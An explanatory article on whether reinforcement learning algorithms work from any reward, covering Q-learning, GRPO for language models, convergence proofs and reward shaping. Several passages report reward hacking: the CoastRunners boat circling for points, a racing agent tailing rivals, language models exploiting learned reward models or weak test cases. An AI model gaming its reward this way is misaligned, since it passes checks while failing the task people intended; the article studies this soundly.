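# Can a reinforcement learning algorithm work from any reward signal?

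## What a reward is and what a learning algorithm does with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a warehouse or a conversation with a user. A rule that people have written or trained then returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm shifts the agent towards behaviour that led to more reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and the video game Dota 2, and more recently to train language models to solve mathematical problems and write code.

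The method doesn't determine what the reward number stands for, so the number may match the designer's wishes closely, loosely or not at all. This raises the question of whether a good enough learning algorithm could work with any reward, or whether choosing the reward is a separate job that no algorithm can do. A very small task is enough to introduce the terms.

### A floor with six cells

In a simple example, a cleaning robot moves around a floor of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. It starts in the bottom-left cell, and its charging dock is in the top-right one. The robot is the agent and the floor is the environment. The state is the cell the robot is in, and its possible actions are to move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was.

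The owner's intended objective is for the robot to be back on its dock with the battery charging. In training, however, the robot gets a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or, for a language model, response. Here the rule assigns 1 for entering the dock cell, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other move. This number is a proxy reward because it stands in for what the owner wants. Reward specification is the task of choosing a proxy that leads to the intended objective.

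A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. On six cells it can be a short table; in larger problems it is usually a neural network. The learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the dock takes three moves and has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, while a five-move zigzag has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With γ = 1, both routes would have a return of 1, and nothing in the training would favour the shorter one.

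The gap of 0.15 between the two routes is the regret of the zigzag. A policy's regret is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. Researchers often add up regret over a whole training run, so a robot that zigzags a hundred times before settling on the short route has a total regret of about 15. Regret counts only the reward that the rule gives, so a robot with no regret may still not do what its owner wants.

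### Where the reward enters the update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each time the robot moves from a cell s to a cell s′, the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ **r** + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

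The step size α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new cell. The bracket holds the difference between what the move now appears to be worth and the old estimate. The reward appears only once, as the bold **r**. All the other quantities are settings or the algorithm's own earlier estimates.

Suppose that the table starts with zeros, that α is 0.5, and that the robot happens to go right, right and up on each attempt. The first attempt changes only the entry for the last move, which rises to 0.5. On the second, the entry for the move before it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the third, the value reaches the starting cell, where the entry for "right" becomes about 0.10. With more attempts the three entries approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the order of the route, and a robot that always picks the highest entry goes straight to its dock. (It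 must try other moves now and then, since the entry for an untried move never changes.)

Suppose a coding error had put the 1 on the bottom-right cell instead of the dock. The same arithmetic would have built a table that leads the robot to that cell and stops it there, and no entry in the table would look wrong.

Policy gradient methods do without such a table for choosing actions. They adjust the parameters of the policy directly, written θ, which in a neural network are its weights. The basic update is

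θ ← θ + α **G** ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The last term is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and G is the return that followed the action. A large positive return produces a large step towards repeating the action, while a negative one produces a step away from it. Again the reward has one way in, this time through **G**.

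In practice, engineers subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from G so that the update favours actions that did better than usual. The difference is called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the action does not change the average direction of the update, and it can make individual updates much less noisy.

Neither formula has a term for what the owner wanted.

### Language models and verifiers

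The same scheme applies to language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. For some years the reward came mostly from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons of responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a simpler arrangement. The model responds to a prompt whose answer a program can check, and that program, called a verifier, gives a fixed reward if the answer is right and 0 if it is not. Other versions give a negative reward for a wrong answer, as in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

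A verifier can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, run a program against unit tests, check a formal proof or look up a fact in a database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of RLVR is that it has no learned reward model, so the only way to fail is for a response to pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This may be too reassuring, because a test suite is also a proxy reward, and this kind of failure includes every gap between passing the tests and solving the problem.

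Most RLVR systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), turn these payments into updates with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

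A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and one of the model's four answers is right. The four rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Answer | Reward r | r − mean | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4,008 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token of the first response receives the advantage +1.73 and every token of the other three receives −0.58, including any sound steps in a calculation that went wrong only at the end. The algorithm then makes a policy gradient update with A in place of G. Usually, a clip limits how much a single update can gain by changing a response's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

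If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

The algorithm uses a mistaken reward in the same way as a correct one. If the answer key mistakenly listed 398, the first two rows of the table would swap rewards, and the update would push the model towards 398 as strongly as it had pushed towards 408.

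GRPO also doesn't depend on where its rewards come from. In *DeepSeekMath*, they came from a learned reward model. A year later the same company, DeepSeek, used GRPO with written rules to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The rules rewarded a correct final answer and putting the reasoning between the required tags, with equal weight on each. Training sampled 16 responses to each question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models at this stage because it had found that the model being trained could exploit them in large training runs.

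R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Neither rule rewarded readability. To reduce the language mixing in the successor, R1, DeepSeek kept GRPO as the optimiser but added a reward for the share of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance.

### Two jobs, and a boat that did one of them

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, treats algorithm design and reward design as separate parts of building an agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly separates designing an agent that is good at optimising reward from constructing a process that gives it suitable rewards. That process includes the reward function, the sensors or data that feed it and, in some systems, a way for the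 user to revise the function.

The division changes how one judges an agent that finds a loophole. For someone testing algorithms, Krakovna and colleagues argue, the loophole is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. For someone who needs the task done it is a failure, and they put the blame on the specification and not on the algorithm. (Reward tampering is a different fault, in which the agent interferes with the reward process itself, for example by altering the code that computes the reward.)

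The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI researchers trained agents on the game as part of an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

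This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the proxy reward but fails at the intended objective. Krakovna and colleagues later described the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to make learning easier. In OpenAI's own account, it was the game's score. The difference matters a little because it means the researchers used an existing score that looked reasonable, without modifying it.

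### Three things "work" can mean

Whether the boat's algorithm worked depends on the standard used to judge it. One standard is how well it maximises the reward it receives, for which regret is the natural measure. The boat did well by this standard, beating human players by 20 percent, though this does not show that its score was the highest possible.

An algorithm that meets that standard only eventually can still be useless, so speed is a second requirement. On a floor of six cells, a robot that moves at random will usually stumble on its dock within a few dozen moves. On a floor of a million cells, with the same reward function and the same update, it would wander for a very long time with a table full of zeros. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes an example from OpenAI Five, the system that learned to play Dota 2. Its designers mostly used a weighted mixture of game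 signals that Dota experts had chosen. When they based the reward only on winning or losing, which was arguably closer to what they wanted, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle.

In the third sense, which most people have in mind, an algorithm works if it achieves the intended objective. The cleaning robot fails by this standard if it rolls into the dock cell at an angle and never touches the charging contacts, even though it collects its full reward. Mathewson distinguishes this from the question of how to optimise a given reward efficiently, and points out how much human judgement goes into even the simplest rewards. In Go the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but someone first had to choose a version of the rules under which a computer could score every finished game.

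Engineers at Sony AI ran into this problem when they trained agents to race in the driving game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded progress around the track. Against a fast enough opponent, the agent learned to follow the car in front, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a collision. The engineers noticed this by watching the agent drive, and then added a reward for overtaking.

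## What algorithms guarantee for an arbitrary reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm can work from practically any reward signal, if "work" means maximising the reward supplied. Several algorithms have proofs that cover practically any reward function, including one chosen by an adversary or one specified only after the agent has finished exploring. Almost all of the assumptions in these proofs concern the environment and the agent's experience of it.

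### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table of Q-values converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 under three conditions:

- No reward is larger in size than some fixed number R.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes α add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

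The third condition requires steps that are large enough in total to correct any wrong starting value, but that shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. The constant 0.5 used to train the cleaning robot does not, but this does no harm on a floor where every move has a predictable result. The guarantee also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, and that the average reward depends only on the current state and action.

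The conditions for convergence don't include what the reward stands for, because the reward affects which values the table converges to, not whether it converges. Q-learning moves each entry in the table towards a target, r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), averaged over the possible next states. When the targets computed from two different tables are subtracted, the reward cancels, and the difference is at most γ times the largest gap between the tables. With γ = 0.9, each round of this calculation shrinks the largest gap by at least 10%, so only one table can stay unchanged under it, and that is the table of optimal values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the uniqueness of the optimal values to this contraction and uses shrinking step sizes to deal with the sampling noise.

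Watkins and Dayan's own proof uses an imaginary card game instead. Each card records one experience's state, action, reward and next state, and the reward can be any number within the bound. The cards form a deck with the latest on top. A player who wants to take action a in state x discards cards from the top until one matches. A biased coin flip then determines whether the player replays that card, receiving its reward and moving to its next state, or keeps searching further down. The Q-table after n experiences holds exactly the optimal values for this game, and as the deck grows the game comes to resemble the real environment.

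Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has since written a proof of convergence in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhang did this because published convergence proofs in the field had contained serious mistakes, some of which experts knew about only by word of mouth. The proof allows any function from states and actions to real numbers as the reward. It needs no separate assumption that rewards are bounded, because a function on finitely many state-action pairs is always bounded.

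These results guarantee success only in the long run, and they assume that the reward rule does not change. A user who grows bored and praises the same behaviour less each week breaks that assumption. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge when the values are stored in something other than a look-up table, such as the neural networks that most current systems use.

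### A reward that changes at every step

In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) studied a setting where an adversary chooses a new reward function at every time step, with values between 0 and 1. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In this setting, the transition probabilities stay fixed and the agent knows them. After each step, it learns the whole reward function for that step, including what it would have earned in other states or with other actions. One of their examples is a shop manager who can model demand, but whose prices and storage costs change for outside reasons.

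An adversary can set every reward to zero, so no algorithm can guarantee a large reward. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore measured regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is the rule for choosing actions that would have collected the most reward if followed for all T steps.

The MDP-E algorithm keeps a set of weights in each state, one for each action. A simpler method would keep one weight for each policy and gradually favor the policies that would have done well, but the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is already 4,096 with four actions on a floor of six cells. When the latest reward function arrives, MDP-E computes the Q-values of its current policy under that function and raises the weights of the actions with high Q-values. Because a Q-value includes later rewards in other states, these local adjustments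 produce a good policy overall. The weights also change slowly, which gives the agent time to reach the states where its new policy would take it.

The average reward per step then falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

4τ²√(log|A| / T) + √(3τ log|A| / T) + 4τ / T

where |A| is the number of actions and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before it stops mattering where the agent started. The proof assumes that every policy forgets its starting point in this way. The number of states does not appear in the bound. With four actions and a mixing time of 5, the guaranteed gap is about 0.12 per step after a million steps and 0.012 after a hundred million.

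This result allows for a strong adversary, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent collects much reward. Suppose a coin flip before each step decides which of two neighbouring cells gives a reward of 1. Any fixed policy collects about a half per step, so an agent that also collects a half has almost no regret, even though someone who knew the coin flips could collect twice as much.

Later researchers studied a harder setting, in which the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and sees only the rewards it receives (bandit feedback). Much of this work concerns linear environments, where the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of each state and action. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) describes how the regret of computationally efficient algorithms over K episodes fell from order K^(14/15) in 2021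 to K^(3/4) in 2024. Halving the average regret per episode takes about 33,000 times as many episodes at the first rate, but only 16 times as many at the second.

Learning is easier when the agent sees the full reward function. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lists a variant of PPO that achieves a K^(3/4) rate without requiring the rewards to follow a linear formula.

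However, these guarantees depend on the adversary controlling only the reward. If it also chooses the transitions, regret may grow exponentially with the length of an episode, according to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), though the increase is less severe when the adversary controls only a few steps.

### Exploring before anyone names the reward

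Engineers often revise a reward several times before they get the behaviour they want, and a conventional algorithm may need new data after each revision. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent could collect enough data once for any reward specified later. Their agent first explores without a reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to expose gaps in its data, and must compute a near-optimal policy without collecting more.

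The procedure has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent sets itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It runs an existing learning algorithm on this reward and keeps the resulting policies, so that it has ways of reaching everywhere it can reach.
2. It picks policies at random from this collection, follows them and records what happens.
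3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. When the real reward function arrives, it plans with the estimated probabilities, using a standard method such as value iteration.

Exploration without a reward thus relies on a large number of made-up rewards, none of which has anything to do with the eventual task.

Jin and colleagues showed that the agent can ignore states that are too hard to reach for it to gather enough data about them. If ε is the acceptable loss of return, S the number of states and H the number of steps in an episode, a state is negligible when no policy reaches it at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, and missing one loses at most H in reward, so ignoring all the negligible states loses at most ε/2 in expected return. On the six-cell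 floor, with episodes of five moves and ε = 0.1, the robot could ignore a cell if its chance of reaching it at any given step was less than about 1 in 3,000.

The algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. The guarantee then covers any number of reward functions at once, even if whoever picks them has seen how the agent did on earlier ones.

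Preparing for every possible reward adds the second factor of S. When the reward is known in advance, the amount of experience required grows with S rather than S², because the agent only has to learn the average value of the states each action leads to. Without a known reward, it has to learn the probability of reaching each state separately, since any of them might turn out to be the rewarded one.

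Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that, when transition probabilities may differ from step to step, an algorithm that explores before knowing the reward needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes. The best algorithms already known match this bound. If the eventual reward comes from a limited list fixed beforehand, on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes is enough at high accuracy. On a floor of a thousand cells, restricting the reward to such a list would cut the exploration by a factor of about a thousand.

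These are worst-case figures. The larger formula gives 1.8 million episodes for the six-cell floor, ignoring constant factors, but a robot whose moves never fail could learn the whole floor by trying each of its 24 moves once.

### One network for every reward

Jin and colleagues' agent still has to plan again for each new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to remove that step too, so that a trained network can turn a reward function into a policy almost immediately.

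For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of rewards. Let M(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a′ in state s′ after starting with action a in state s. Then Q(s, a) is the sum of M(s, a, s′, a′) × r(s′, a′) over all pairs (s′, a′). For the robot that goes right, right and up, M gives weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to its three moves. If the owner replaced the reward at the dock with a reward of 5 on the second move, the new return could be calculated from the same weights as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, without the robot moving again.

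This only evaluates a policy that the agent already has, while the best policy depends on the reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) addresses this problem with forward-backward representations. It trains a family of policies, each labelled by a vector z of d numbers, and two functions that also output vectors. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where policy z will go after taking action a in state s, and the backward function B(s′, a′) describes how an agent reaches the pair (s′, a′). Without using any reward, training adjusts both functions until, for every policy in the family, their product F·B matches M relative to how often each pair (s′, a′) occurs in the data.

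Given a reward function r, the agent averages r(s, a) × B(s, a) over its stored data to get a vector z. It then follows policy z, which in each state takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z)·z. By construction, F(s, a, z)·z is this policy's own Q-value for the new reward. A policy is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function, so policy z is optimal and the agent finds it without any search.

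If training is perfect, the method works for every bounded reward function. If F·B is off by ε on average, the policy's expected return for a given reward function falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that bound is 300ε times the largest reward.

The method is limited by the vector z, which has to hold everything the agent will know about the reward. A reward function contains more information than d numbers can hold, so the result is necessarily approximate, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Touati and Ollivier acknowledged that their agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions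 as there are pairs of states and actions, which means 24 for the six-cell floor and infinitely many for a robot arm with continuous joints. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal Q-values is always arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

Zheng and colleagues found a second problem, in the training. F has to describe policies that are themselves derived from F, and this circularity breaks the contraction argument that proves Q-learning converges. Whether FB training converges remains an open question. In a test environment with just three states and three actions, clear errors remained after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, represents only the policy that collected the data, then improves on it once for whatever reward is given. In the same environment, it converged to its own, easier target within 40,000 steps.

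Across ten simulated control domains, one-step FB did 24% better on average than the original method, but results varied widely. The score for a four-legged robot rose from 246 to 645, while the score for a two-legged walker fell from 400 to 379. On a task with a single cube, one-step FB scored 3 and the best rival method scored 30. The simplification also loses the guarantee of optimality, because one improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy.

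Researchers now call networks of this kind behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as models that give near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no extra computation. Zheng and colleagues' evidence suggests that they do not yet fully meet this definition.

Even so, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a forward-backward model in simulation and ran it on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. A user can give the same policy a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to copy, and it carries out each without retraining. In simulation with randomised physical conditions, it earned an average return of 222 on reward tasks, compared with 299 for a version that had full information about the robot's state and was tested under ideal conditions.

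The G1's policy, however, maximises a weighted sum of the user's reward and two terms that Li and colleagues added. One penalises behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit, which can damage the hardware, and the other favours movements resembling recorded human motion. So although the team built the robot to accept any reward, they chose in advance what it should avoid whatever the user asked for.

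### The same algorithm on a reward and its negation

None of these guarantees depends on whether the reward is the intended one, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose its owner trains it twice by Q-learning, with the same settings and step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first run uses the original reward function. In the second, someone has typed a minus sign, so entering the dock earns −1 instead of 1. The conditions for convergence hold in both runs, since the largest reward has size 1 and the robot keeps trying every move indefinitely.

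In the first run, the entry for moving up into the dock goes from 0 to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 on its way to 1, and this value spreads back along the route as before. In the second run, the entries for moving up into the dock and for entering it from the left both go from 0 to −1/2, −2/3 and −3/4 on their way to −1. These negative values don't spread back, because the robot can choose another move worth 0 from either neighbouring cell. Every other entry stays at 0, and the robot ends up wandering the floor and avoiding its dock for ever.

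| Behaviour after training | Return with +1 at the dock | Regret | Return with −1 at the dock | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the dock | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.81 |
| Never enters the dock | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Each robot has zero regret under the reward it was trained on, so the algorithm met its guarantee both times. Each would have a regret of 0.81 under the other robot's reward.

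The other methods behave the same way. Reward-free exploration would use the same data for both tasks. Its rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so the second reward would have to be 1 − r, which ranks policies exactly as −r does when episodes have fixed length. In a forward-backward model, changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of z, and one trained network contains both the policy that seeks the dock and the one that avoids it. MDP-E would adapt if an adversary switched from one reward to the other halfway through, and its regret bound would still hold.

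Return, regret and ε are all measured in terms of the supplied reward, so a proof about them holds whether that reward is the one the owner intended or the one with the typing error. The two training runs differ only in the sign of one number, so the second robot has no evidence that its owner wanted it on the dock. The no free lunch theorem for corrupt rewards is a general form of this problem.

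## Which changes to a reward leave the task the same

Changing the sign of the cleaning robot's reward reversed its task, but doubling the reward would not have changed the task. The short route would have a return of 1.62 and the zigzag about 1.31, so the short route would still be better. An algorithm loses nothing by ignoring a change like this, so its designer can try to make the algorithm ignore it.

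Whether two rewards define the same task depends on what the reward is for. The usual requirement is that the optimal policies stay the same. A stricter one is that the ranking of all policies stays the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group reward functions that share a chosen property, such as having the same optimal policies. Someone who learns a reward function from data only to find an optimal policy can use any function in the true reward's group.

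### Multiplying and adding

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out. Multiplying by zero would make all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the task if the task never ends, because it raises the discounted return of every policy by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each reward adds 100 to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

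In an episodic task, where each attempt ends, the agent's behaviour can affect how many times it receives the constant. Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 lies five steps from the start, an episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and there is no discounting. A pit next to the start also ends the episode but gives no reward.

| Behaviour | Original return | With 1 added per step | With 3 subtracted per step |
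|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Wanders for all 100 steps | 0 | 100 | −300 |
| Wanders, then reaches the goal on step 100 | 10 | 110 | −290 |
| Steps into the pit at once | 0 | 1 | −3 |

With 1 added to the reward at each step, wandering earns a total of 100, compared with 15 for going straight to the goal, and the best plan is to reach the goal at the last possible step. Wandering earns more than the direct route whenever the added constant exceeds 10/95, or about 0.105, and any positive constant makes it better to arrive late.

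Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Designers often give a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry. The original reward here doesn't encourage hurrying, since it gives 10 whether the agent arrives on step 5 or step 100. But if the penalty exceeds 2.5 per step, the agent does best to jump into the pit.

The constant would be harmless if every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, because every policy would then receive it 100 times.

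### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers also add shaping rewards, which can vary from state to state, to guide an agent through a task whose real reward comes late. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used them to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

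Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. Going straight from the first position to the goal therefore returns 100 − 3 = 97. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The direct route now returns 106, but an agent that moves back and forth for more than 212 moves collects more than that without ever reaching the goal.

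Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be anything but usually says roughly how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, with each bonus discounted like any other reward, the total is

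[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term approaches zero in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. The second term depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount.

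For the bicycle, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now incurs a penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore reduces the return by 2, the same as without the bonus. The direct ride again returns 106, 9 more than its original return, and every other ride from the same start to the goal also gains 9.

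Klassen notes that setting Φ(s) to the best return available from s makes learning easy, because the best return under the new reward is then zero everywhere. The cleaning robot's starting cell would have a potential of 0.81, and the next two cells on its route 0.9 and 1. Every correct move would then earn exactly 0, while bumping into a wall at the start would immediately earn −0.081. The robot could tell good moves from bad ones without waiting for the value of the dock to spread back. A designer who already knew these values would have no need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is a guess, such as the negative of the distance to the goal.

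Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless one assumes more about how the environment works, any change other than positive scaling or potential-based shaping can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies to work by Porteus in 1975, and cite later work that extends it to potentials that change over time.

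Other changes are safe if the designer knows more about the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If a move leads to one of two cells with equal probability and the reward is 1 either way, the designer could give 2 in one cell and 0 in the other. The optimal policies would stay the same, but only while the two cells are equally likely. Potential-based shaping doesn't depend on these probabilities, so it would still be safe if a slippery floor changed them.

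Potential-based shaping ensures only that the bonus itself doesn't change the task. If an agent could already earn reward by going round in circles, as it could in CoastRunners, adding the bonus won't correct that.

### Where an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which may not be zero in an episodic task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so shaping changes the best choice from the second to the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

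Grześ's earlier proposal, to give no bonus on the final move, doesn't solve the problem because a designer could give the same misleading potentials to the states just before the end. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. If the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the usual potential applies. An agent that has collected bonuses by moving to states of high potential then loses them at the end.

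This also explains why adding a constant to every reward is safe in tasks that never end but not in tasks that do. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 in every state, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. If the task ends, the final state needs a potential of 0 to keep the task unchanged, so the last move must earn a bonus of 10 instead of 1. That 10 is the discounted value of receiving 1 on that move and on every later move forever. It makes up for the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing, and without it the agent has a reason not to finish.

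### How a harmless constant slows learning

Even when a change leaves the task the same, a practical algorithm may learn much worse after it. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, show why for constants in continuing tasks. The value of a state s under a policy π, meaning the expected discounted return from that state, is the sum of three parts:

v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

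Here r(π) is the average reward per step under the policy, and ṽ(s) measures how much better or worse than average it is to be in s. The error e(s) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The first part is the same in every state, so it doesn't help in choosing between states, but it can be by far the largest of the three.

In one example, an agent cycles through three states, A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two moves give 0, so the average reward per move is 1.

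| State | Value at γ = 0.8 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.99 minus the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.15 | 11.07 | 101.01 | 1.01 |
| B | 3.93 | 8.97 | 98.99 | −1.01 |
| C | 4.92 | 9.96 | 99.99 | −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99 the offset is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the values of the best and worst states differ by only about 2%. A neural network whose estimates are off by 2% could easily rank them in the wrong order. A table of values would eventually become accurate, but if its entries start at zero, each one has to rise to about 100 separately before the differences between them are of much use.

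Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward. A running average of past rewards is good enough when the agent is evaluating the policy it follows. Q-learning, however, estimates the values of the best policy while following a more exploratory one, and the two may have different averages. Naik and colleagues therefore adjust R̄ with the same error that Q-learning uses to correct its table:

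δ = r − R̄ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η is a constant that sets how fast R̄ moves. If the rewards keep turning out higher than the table and R̄ together predict, both go up. Ordinary Q-learning is the special case in which R̄ stays at zero. It still converges under the conditions that Watkins and Dayan set out, so what a poor estimate of the average costs is speed.

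Naik and colleagues tested this on a queuing problem. Jobs of four priorities arrive one at a time, and the agent earns a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each one it accepts, but each accepted job occupies a server for a while. At γ = 0.99, the typical value Q-learning learned was about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, the figures were about 1,434 and 0.51. Only the uncentered version learned worse at high discount factors.

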